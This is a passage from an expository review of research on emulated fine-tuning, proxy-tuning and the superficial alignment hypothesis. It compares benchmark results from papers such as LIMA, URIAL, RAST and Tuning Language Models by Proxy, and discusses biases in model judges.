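| Up-scaled, weight 1.0 | 22.0% |
| Up-scaled, weight 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Up-scaled, weight 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70B chat | 28.0% |

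Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that the strongest weight closes 84 per cent of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models. The large base model accounts for most of this, since it solves 20.7 per cent of the problems without any delta. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 70B model's score by 7.3 points, but adding the small pair's delta at the normal weight raised it by only 1.3, so the small delta carries over little of what large-scale fine-tuning did for programming. We can't tell from first attempts alone whether the missing six points are new skill or more reliable use of existing skill.

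### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Some requests set two aims of fine-tuning against each other. The example in the paper is a user who wants to know how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where a more helpful answer is a more harmful one. Developers normally fix the balance during training and must train again to change it. Mitchell and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B by direct preference optimization, one on preferences for helpful answers and the other on preferences for harmless ones, and mixed their deltas while generating text:

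mixed delta = λ · helpful delta + (1 − λ) · harmless delta

Setting λ to 1 gives the purely helpful model, and 0 gives the purely harmless one. On Anthropic-HH prompts, values in between gave a smooth range of compromises. GPT-4 again judged the answers, this time estimating harm as well. When Mitchell and colleagues added the mixed deltas to the 70B base model, they got more helpfulness for the same share of harmful answers.

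At 7B, the base model's predictions cancel out of the mixture, leaving λ times the helpful model's log-probabilities plus (1 − λ) times the harmless model's. This is an average of two chat models, so it doesn't separate pre-training from fine-tuning. The 70B result is more informative because it shows that a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, learned entirely at small scale, still works when a larger base model supplies the rest of the prediction. This fits the view that fine-tuning selects a manner of responding, but it provides little evidence about facts, because neither rating in this experiment measured accuracy.

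### Where the extra pre-training makes a difference

Mitchell and colleagues compared the small chat model's probabilities with the up-scaled model's at every token of a reply to find out which words up-scaling changes. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the invented table for the Yo-Yo Ma question, the distance between the two models is 0.39, because 39 per cent of the probability moves from Beijing to Paris.

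In the reply about the calories in cauliflower, one of the few large shifts was in the calorie figure, which the extra pre-training presumably made more accurate. Another was in the statement that calories depend on the cauliflower's size and weight, where up-scaling made "weight" more likely and "fresh" less likely. This change in wording has no obvious bearing on accuracy. The speed-up from speculative decoding suggests that large shifts are rare in other replies too, but we can't tell from it how many of them concern facts.

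Mitchell and colleagues tested leaving improbable tokens uncorrected. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 across the settings. If they used 256 prompts here too, the largest rise in errors, about 0.05 per prompt, is roughly one standard error and could be noise, so the test gives no good reason to prefer any of the settings.

### How reliable were GPT-4's error counts?

Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's fact-checking with people's. They had Falcon-40b-instruct, another chat model, answer 100 ELI5 questions, and paid crowd workers to count the errors in its answers. Because people can disagree about what counts as a single fact, the researchers compared only whether each judge had found any error in an answer. GPT-4 and the workers agreed on 61 per cent of the answers.

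That is not much agreement. Mitchell and colleagues chose this chat model because GPT-4 judged its rate of factual errors to be close to one half, and someone who labelled such answers by tossing a coin would agree with GPT-4 50 per cent of the time.

They then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77 per cent, with a standard error of 7.8 points. They conclude that GPT-4 is a much more accurate judge than crowd workers with limited time. The evidence supports this, although they do not state whether they knew which label was GPT-4's when they decided. They did not recheck the labels on which GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed, so the evidence does not establish GPT-4's overall accuracy. It would be about 91 per cent if all of those labels were right, and lower if any were wrong.

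GPT-4 can make mistakes as a judge without distorting the comparison. Suppose it detects only 70 per cent of the real errors and adds an imaginary one to every tenth answer. If these rates are the same for all four systems, the imaginary errors cancel in the subtractions and the factor of 0.7 cancels in the division, so the normalised scores stay the same apart from extra noise. Serious distortion arises only if the rates differ between systems.

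The check with human labels cannot rule that out, because it used answers from a single model. It also tested whether GPT-4 could tell if an answer contained an error, while the main experiment used the number of errors. For helpfulness, Mitchell and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's judgments with people's and relied on earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge.

### Style, length and silence

GPT-4 counted errors using only the answer, not the user's question, so a vague or irrelevant answer could receive a perfect score. Answers also earned no credit for correct statements, so a system could improve its factuality score by saying less. Large-scale fine-tuning might teach a model to hedge or leave out doubtful details, which would look like a gain in knowledge. The scores would have been easier to interpret if Mitchell and colleagues had also reported the number of correct statements.

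Fine-tuning can lower the error rate without a larger base model. In *Finetuning Language Models for Factuality*, 7B models fine-tuned to be factual made about half as many errors as the Llama-2 chat model when writing biographies and answering medical questions. The error rate reflects how a model uses its knowledge as well as how much it has.

The helpfulness score may have the opposite problem and reflect accuracy too little. By GPT-4's counts, the down-scaled Falcon model made more factual errors than the small chat model, yet it obtained about two-thirds of the possible gain in helpfulness. A well-informed user is unlikely to have been pleased with those answers. When estimating satisfaction, GPT-4 may have rewarded confident, well-organised replies whose mistakes it did not detect.

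Later studies of model judges make this suspicion more plausible. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other in plain prose. Each model's score was its share of verdicts for markdown minus its share for plain prose, so an impartial judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time.

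Whether a judge model favours longer answers depends on the model. In Soumik's tests, when one answer merely expanded on the other, the Llama and Gemini judges tended to choose the longer one, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, which concerns reviews of academic papers, found that rephrasing or lengthening a text could raise the score GPT-4o gave it. Mitchell and colleagues told GPT-4 that longer answers are not necessarily better, but they did not test whether this instruction worked.

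*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 with five from 2026. The newer judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, so they have largely lost this well-known bias, though they are not free of bias. The study also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These were more biased than the 2026 judges, but both kinds did badly on the same prompts.

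None of these studies tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiments by Soumik and by Lukassen and colleagues also had judges choose between two answers, whereas GPT-4 had rated one answer at a time. So these results cannot be used to correct the old scores. A preference for formatting would have distorted the comparison only if the four systems formatted their answers differently. The small chat model already wrote like an assistant, so a general preference for assistant-like text would not explain why a larger delta scored higher. But if large-scale fine-tuning produced tidier lists, the down-scaled model would have produced them too, and gained helpfulness points that a human user might not have given.

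This objection applies less to the factuality result. Most of the reduction in errors came from the larger base model, and the up-scaled model got its fine-tuned behaviour from the same pair of small models as the small chat model. The objection still applies in part, because up-scaling can change an answer's length or level of detail.

### No repetition on newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated this four-way comparison on newer models. The closest recent work, *To Intervene or Not* (2026), uses small fine-tuned models to guide larger base models, among them Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. It intervenes only where the base model is uncertain (by default, where the most probable token has a probability below 0.4), rather than adding a behaviour delta at every token. The guided models did better than the same base models alone, which confirms that small models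 can pass on useful behaviour to newer and larger ones. But the work has no counterpart to down-scaling, so it cannot show whether larger pre-training and larger fine-tuning still bring different benefits.

The question matters more for current models than for those of 2023. Vicuna and Falcon's chat models learned by imitating conversations, and Llama-2's chat models also learned from human preferences. None of them went through the long reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that developers now use to improve reasoning. That kind of fine-tuning is the most likely to add skills the model did not learn in pre-training.

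## Does a small model's tuning carry over to a large one on benchmarks?

Fine-tuning a small model can give a large base model nearly all the conversational behaviour of a large chat model, but a smaller share of its arithmetic and programming ability. The first benchmark evidence came from Llama-2 in 2024. Mitchell and colleagues had used the formula mainly to separate the stages of training. Liu and colleagues wanted a substitute that takes less compute than fine-tuning a large model, so in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* they measured how closely the same formula matches direct fine-tuning. They call the method proxy-tuning because a small model is fine-tuned in place of the large one.

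In their main experiment, they added the behaviour delta of the 7B pair to the 70B base model and calculated

gap closed = (mixed − large base) / (large tuned − large base)

The average over five scores was 88 per cent. This measure tends to give higher figures than the normalised score of Mitchell and colleagues, because it starts from a base model that often fails to answer the question at all, while theirs starts from the small chat model.

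### The gap test by test

AlpacaFarm contains 805 open-ended requests, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer is better than an older OpenAI model's. GSM8K counts correct final answers to word problems. ToxiGen presents a list of hateful sentences and measures how often the model continues them with more hateful text, so a lower score is better. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues used it both as multiple choice and with free answers, which had to be true and informative.

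| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat | Gap closed by proxy-tuning | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |

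The average hides a wide spread. Conversational behaviour carried over almost whole, while only about half of the gain in arithmetic did.

The last column shows how much of the gap the 7B chat model closes by itself. The average is 76 per cent, so most of proxy-tuning's 88 per cent is behaviour that a small chat model already has. On the normalised scale of Mitchell and colleagues, proxy-tuning scores 0.70 on AlpacaFarm, 0.31 on GSM8K and 0.27 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

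The base model's 9.6 per cent on GSM8K probably understates its arithmetic. Liu and colleagues gave no model any solved examples, because the Llama-2 chat models struggled with the examples' format. Base models can do much better with examples. Llama-3.1-8B, which is newer but far smaller than Llama-2-70B, scored 55.3 per cent with five examples in a test by Hayase and colleagues. If examples alone had raised Llama-2-70B to 32 per cent, they would have matched the whole effect of proxy-tuning on this test. The 53 per cent is therefore a share of the difference in scores without examples, and some of that difference is not arithmetic skill.

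Examples in the prompt don't explain every gain, though. Fan and colleagues gave a 13B base model five examples per task, and it still did worse than the same model steered by a 7B pair, with the strength of the steering adjusted at each token. They had mostly tuned their small models on the benchmarks' training sets, so the delta reflected far more task-specific training than five examples could provide.

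### Trivia and word problems

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models of each size directly on a task. For TriviaQA, they trained on 88,000 quiz questions with short answers and tested on other questions from the same collection. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

| Task | 70B base | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
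| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

The trivia result is close to what the filtering hypothesis predicts. Fine-tuning taught the small model to give a short answer in the expected form, and the large base model supplied facts that the small one lacked. The proxy-tuned model did almost as well as a 70B model trained on all 88,000 questions, so training the large model directly can't have added many useful facts.

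Fan and colleagues found similar evidence with an even smaller pair. They fine-tuned a 1.1B model on TriviaQA, where it scored 33.7 per cent, while a 13B base model scored 36.4. When they used the small pair to steer the 13B model, with adjustable weights, it reached 53.8, compared with 56.4 after full fine-tuning. The tuned 1.1B model scored lower than the 13B base model, so facts from the small model are an unlikely source of the gain.

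On GSM8K, proxy-tuning closed 53 per cent of the gap when the small model had trained on general conversation and 76 per cent when it had trained on word problems, so half is not a fixed limit for arithmetic. Even with the word problems, the proxy-tuned model scored 14 points below the large model tuned directly. Format does not explain this difference, because more than 99.7 per cent of the proxy-tuned answers ended with the final number after four hash signs, as in the training data.

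### Truthfulness and style

When the models answered TruthfulQA questions in their own words, 92.3 per cent of the proxy-tuned 70B model's answers were true, compared with 85.8 per cent for the 70B chat model it was meant to imitate. Slightly fewer of its answers were informative, at 92.8 per cent compared with 93.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

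Their other scores make this explanation doubtful. The 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on free answers that were both true and informative, although it is very unlikely to have preserved more knowledge. In the multiple-choice version, the proxy-tuned model scored 9 points lower than the 70B chat model. The high truthfulness score may therefore come from the small chat model's tendency to question a false premise or decline to answer.

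The chat models' prompts also included standing instructions not to share false information, which the base models' prompts lacked. In the mixture, only the small chat model received these instructions, so the difference between the small models included the effect of the prompt as well as that of fine-tuning.

To find out what the delta changes, Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model with its proxy-tuned version. At each position, they measured how much the delta raised the probability of the token that the proxy-tuned model ranked first. In GSM8K solutions, the average rise was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the calculation is set up, and 0.056 to the right, where the result is given. They conclude that fine-tuning contributes more to reasoning steps than to factual statements. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. After "16 − 3 =", a base model may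 already give the next token a probability near 1, which leaves little room for a rise.

In the TruthfulQA answers, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally", "While" and "common" (typically in "is a common myth"), which are matters of style. But the analysis covered only words that occurred at least 100 times, and the names and dates that carry facts rarely occur that often. The analysis therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning changes style, but doesn't rule out that it also changes facts.

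### Code and recent news

The results for programming fit the filtering hypothesis less well. CodeLlama-7B-Python is Llama-2-7B trained further on code, especially Python. Liu and colleagues used it with its base model to steer Llama-2-70B on HumanEval, allowing ten attempts per problem. The 70B base model solved 62.0 per cent of the problems, the proxy-tuned 70B model 70.7 and the 70B version of CodeLlama 89.2, so proxy-tuning closed 32 per cent of the gap. The 7B code model alone solved 68.9 per cent. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the proxy-tuned model scored 50.6 per cent, below the 7B code model's 53.6.

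Adding the difference between the 70B and 7B base models to the small code model raised its score by 1.8 points on one test and lowered it by 3 on the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pre-training no longer helps once a model has specialised. That can't be the whole explanation, because scale helped a great deal when the large model was itself trained on code. The 70B CodeLlama beat the 7B one by 20 points on HumanEval.

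Liu and colleagues also transferred knowledge of recent events to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not access. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They retrieved ten articles for each question and continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on them, which raised Llama's own score from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. They then applied the difference between the original and updated Llama's predictions to GPT-3.5, but only for the letters of the answer options, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens. GPT-3.5's score rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

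The gain is small, and the conditions were favourable because the training articles came from searches for the test questions. It is still hard to explain unless the delta contains facts, because a model with a 2021 cutoff could not have learned the later news in its own pre-training, although it could guess some answers.

The code model and the news model were both made by further next-token training on new documents, which is closer to mid-training than to the light tuning that makes a chat assistant. Their results confirm in practice that a behaviour delta can hold skills and facts, but they don't show that the delta from ordinary chat tuning holds much of either.

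### A delta from another model family

A small pair can also steer a large model that another organisation pre-trained on different data. In 2025, Hayase and colleagues used their byte-level method to steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat another model's, with a correction for length, and MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects.

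| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, five examples | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The comparison doesn't include a directly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so the gap can't be calculated. On AlpacaEval 2, adding the larger base model did not improve the small model's score. On MMLU, the base model alone did little better than guessing among four options. This was probably because of how it responded to the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge, since the same weights scored 59.5 when combined with the small pair.

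On GSM8K, the mixture scored more than 20 points above either model alone. This is the strongest result because every model was given five solved examples, so a missing demonstration of the task cannot explain the gain. The small pair presumably contributed the step-by-step approach, while the larger model got more of the steps right.

### Reasoning from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a harder case than chat tuning, which may mostly change style. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with Qwen-2.5 models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning on mathematics. It added the deltas from smaller pairs of base and tuned models to the 32B base model. The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

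| Test | 32B base | With 7B delta | With 14B delta | RL-trained 32B | Gap closed, 7B | Gap closed, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 82% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 54% | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 35% | 74% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 87% | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 73% | 88% |
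| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 50% | 85% |

The 7B delta closed 63 per cent of the gap on average and the 14B delta 85 per cent. The trained 7B model alone would close 30 per cent of the gap and the trained 14B model 65 per cent, so the large base model contributed a good deal in both cases. The percentages for single tests are less certain. For example, the base model scored 3.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, by answering one correctly. The base scores also come from always taking the most probable token, whereas the others are averages over 32 runs with random sampling.

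Ouyang and colleagues expected a small model's tuning to carry over to a large one because reinforcement learning seems to change few tokens. They fed the trained 32B model's solutions to 50 problems into its base model, one token at a time, and the base model's top-ranked token matched the next token in the solution at 95 per cent of positions. The differences were mostly at words that begin a check, a correction or another approach. This result is consistent with fine-tuning selecting behaviour the base model already has, but it is weak evidence for that, because 5 per cent of a 500-token solution is 25 tokens, and a change of method at one of them can determine the answer.

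Transfer was less complete in models that also take images. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) started from large Qwen2.5-VL models that were already instruction-tuned, so the delta transferred only the effect of reinforcement learning. With a 7B pair and a 72B model, the method closed 60 per cent of the gap on MathVista, 53 per cent on MathVerse and 24 per cent on MathVision, all tests of mathematics with pictures. At 32B, the figures were 83, 42 and 38 per cent, but the gaps were only 2 to 4 points wide, so small fluctuations in the scores change these percentages a lot.

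Transfer was erratic in another of their results. Reinforcement learning raised one 7B model's MathVision score by just 0.2 points, from 25.1 to 25.3. Applying the delta from that training raised the 32B model's score by 2.4 points but lowered the 72B model's by 1.9. Xiao and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the delta carries reasoning patterns and not knowledge, but the decline at 72B suggests that chance contributed to both changes.

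Long chains of reasoning transferred least. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5B model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its delta raised Qwen2.5-32B's average on six tests of mathematics, science and programming from 35.0 to 42.5 per cent. A 32B model fine-tuned on 800,000 solutions of the same kind averaged 60.2 per cent, so the delta closed 30 per cent of the gap.

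### Why part of the gain stays behind

The missing part could be learning that only a large model can do, or an error from adding one model's delta to another. Changing the weight on the delta helps to tell these apart because it changes the method but not the models. Fan and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B with 7B pairs on five tasks. Plain proxy-tuning closed 81 per cent of the gap to full fine-tuning, and choosing a new weight at each token closed 90 per cent. (Their published figure of 96.4 per cent divides one average score by the other, without subtracting the base model's score.) About half of what plain proxy-tuning missed was therefore due to the method, since better weights recovered it with the same small models.

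The weight also mattered in *ProxyThinker*. With the best of 15 weights, the 32B model scored 40.3 per cent on MathVision and 57.2 per cent on MathVerse, almost the same as the model with its own reinforcement learning. These scores overstate the benefit, because Xiao and colleagues chose the best weights using the test problems.

Adding a delta can also make the large model worse than it was before. With a 1.1B pair fine-tuned for the task, plain proxy-tuning lowered the 13B base model's MMLU score from 51.3 to 39.9 per cent, and Fan and colleagues recovered most of the loss with their adjustable weights. A lack of large-scale learning can't explain this drop, because it would at worst leave the score unchanged. The small pair's errors evidently carried over along with its behaviour.

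Larger pairs transfer more. In *RAST*, the share of the gap closed at 32B rises from about 27 per cent with a 1.5B pair to 63 with 7B and 85 with 14B. (The 1.5B average uses a corrected figure for Minerva, where the paper prints 84 per cent but its scores give 33.) The 1.5B pair was also handicapped by a prompt different from the one used in its training. Even without that problem, the trend could mean either that the missing part needs scale or that transfer depends on how similar the models are, because a 14B model has learned more than a 1.5B one and also makes predictions more like the 32B model's. Ouyang and colleagues found that transfer was better when the deltas of two sizes pointed in more similar directions.

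One comparison by Zhang and colleagues counts against the idea that the large model must learn much more. Their 1.5B model was trained on 800,000 worked solutions, and its delta brought the 32B model to 42.5 per cent. Another 32B model, fine-tuned directly on only 1,000 examples, averaged 51.7 per cent. A thousand examples are unlikely to teach many new skills, so it is more likely that the large model could already solve these problems and that the small pair's delta was a poor way to bring out that ability. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the small model on problems that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. This raised the average by only one point, so a modest adjustment of the small model doesn't remove the mismatch.

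*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models reinforcement learning as a change in how often a model chooses each strategy. The best strategy may depend on the model's size, which offers a further explanation that requires neither new skills nor an arithmetical error. Suppose a problem can be solved by algebra or by trial and error, and a small and a large base model both choose each method half the time. The small model succeeds 20 per cent of the time with algebra and 50 per cent with trial and error, so training leads it to use trial and error 90 per cent of the time. The large model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with algebra and 60 per cent with trial and error.

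With the small pair's delta, the large model also uses trial and error 90 per cent of the time, and its success rate falls from 75 to 63 per cent. Its own fine-tuning would have favoured algebra, and if it used algebra 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed in 87 per cent of attempts. In this invented case, fine-tuning teaches no new skill at either size, yet the small model's tuning does not help the large one. A gap that remains after transfer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that fine-tuning added abilities.

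Sampling several answers per problem gives this view some support in mathematics. In *RAST*, the 32B model with the 14B delta solved at least as many problems as the RL-trained 32B model on all six tests when allowed up to 32 attempts per problem. It did worse on single attempts mostly because it was less reliable. Llama-2's programming scores are harder to explain by reliability, because the tests already allowed ten attempts and the proxy-tuned model still scored 18.5 points below the 70B CodeLlama on HumanEval.

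## How little does it take to turn a base model into an assistant?

Researchers have reduced fine-tuning until it could hardly have taught the model anything, and still got assistant-like answers from base models. They have done this with a thousand examples, with a prompt of under 700 words, and even with three hand-written rules. For conversation, these results strongly support the filtering hypothesis. The same methods do less well on arithmetic and multi-step questions, and researchers disagree about whether this means the base model lacks those abilities.

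### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B version of Meta's first Llama model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, and called the result LIMA. They took 600 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, and 50 exercises from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant.

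Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against OpenAI's DaVinci003. These four models had different pre-training from LIMA, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A fifth model, Alpaca 65B, started from the same base model as LIMA and was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, yet the workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

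The Alpaca result shows that a large set of examples can do worse than a small, careful one. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a large, careful set would do better still, using a 7B model and filtered Stack Exchange answers. They found that up to 16 times as many examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Leaving out the quality filter lowered the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

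None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a follow-up question, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. Failed replies fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. The sample is small and the researchers graded the replies themselves, but 30 dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch.

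LIMA was less dependable than the commercial assistants. In a manual check of 50 answers, half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked. The training set had only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to six of ten prompts with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer. They also conclude that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, which goes beyond their evidence because they measured which answers people preferred and did not count how many were correct.

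### A prompt and no training

Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the Llama-2 7B chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then gave its base model each prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens that fine-tuning had moved up were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and clustered near the start of answers. The base model would also have chosen most of the words that stated facts.

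This count favors the base model because the chat model has written everything before the token in question. It measures how the base model would continue a good answer, but not whether it would ever have begun one.

Lin and colleagues had base models write whole answers using a fixed prompt they called URIAL. The 671-word prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample exchanges. The sample answers typically address the question in a friendly tone, list numbered points and end with a short summary. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT rated their safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. For Llama-2-70B, the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with the prompt, below its chat version's 4.47.

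Style accounts for much of this. With plainly written examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. The URIAL prompt raised its safety score from 1.97 to 4.29 and its factuality score from 3.56 to 4.16. Three fixed examples can't supply facts about a thousand different questions, so the model may have used its existing knowledge better when it wrote fuller answers, or GPT-4 may have rated tidy answers as more factual, as later work on model judges would suggest.

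The result also depends on the models and the test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. On the first question, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched their official fine-tuned versions, and both were among the models Lin and colleagues had used. Scores were much lower on the follow-up questions, probably because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. LIMA had the same weakness before 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

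### Answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses alone, leaving every prompt blank. A judge model then compared its answers with those of a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the complete examples. The model trained only on responses won 43.3 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent would have meant equal quality. The base model, with no fine-tuning, won 2.4 per cent.

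The base model must therefore already be able to match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability it gave to the right response with the probability it gave to a response to a different question. The right response had the higher probability in 80.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.4 per cent after fine-tuning. The base model fails as an assistant because it gives something else, such as another question, a higher probability than either response.

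Training on one narrow task had a similar effect. The table gives percentage win rates against the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without prompts | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 1,000 arithmetic word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| 571 poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
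| 1,000 chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model fine-tuned only on math word problems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how the American states got their names, though its answers to unrelated questions often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. Models fine-tuned on chess games were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game, possibly because the opening moves are so predictable.

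Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with three hand-written rules. They combined the rules with the base model using the arithmetic of emulated fine-tuning, with the rules in place of the behaviour delta. One rule makes the end of the answer more likely as the answer grows, another penalises tokens already used, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts at every step. For example, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model tended to begin needless refusals with such words. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons. With any one rule removed, it won between 10 and 16 per cent.

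Three rules can't contain knowledge about the states or anything else, so whatever was right in those answers came from pre-training. A possible objection to the token counts of Lin and colleagues is that even a few changes can be hard to get right. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, takes all the strong engine's skill. The three rules show that, for conversation at least, very simple changes can produce some of an assistant's behaviour.

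They only partly turn a base model into an assistant, because a model with a win rate of 24 per cent still loses about three comparisons in four, and its opponent was a 7B model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples. Another possible explanation is that pre-training already included conversations between users and assistants. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule this out for Llama-2, so they also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally put such data into its pre-training, and the results were similar.

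### Style levels off, arithmetic keeps improving

These experiments mostly relied on judgments of how good an answer looked, which Raghavendra and colleagues showed can be misleading for mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the other copy 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it favoured friendly explanations with wrong results over terse ones with right results. It preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4 per cent of cases and the other copy's in 0.24 per cent.

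GPT-4o, however, preferred the copy with task-specific training more often than the LIMA copy on multi-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another (such as which government post was held by the actress who played a certain role). The copy with task-specific training answered 36 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 21 per cent for the LIMA copy. The test had only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

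Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the wrong answers. A hundred training examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and calculation errors kept declining as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and then to the full 7,500. The researchers take this as a sign that models don't acquire all their abilities in pre-training, though they allow that fine-tuning may instead teach a model to apply its reasoning more effectively.

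The second reading is at least as plausible. Hayase and colleagues tested the base model of a close successor, Llama-3.1-8B. With five solved examples in the prompt, it scored higher than Llama-3-8B did after training on a thousand. The two tests used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but evidently a model of this kind can triple its score after training on a thousand examples without learning much arithmetic from them. The improvement does refute the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a model has nothing left to gain once it has picked up the format.

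*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, examines where in the network the change has to happen. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer multiplies that list by a matrix to obtain a logit for every token. Chen and colleagues froze all the other layers of Llama-2 and trained only a correction to the output matrix, to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to the chat model's. Only the frozen layers relate words to one another, so the researchers count whatever the correction achieves as superficial.

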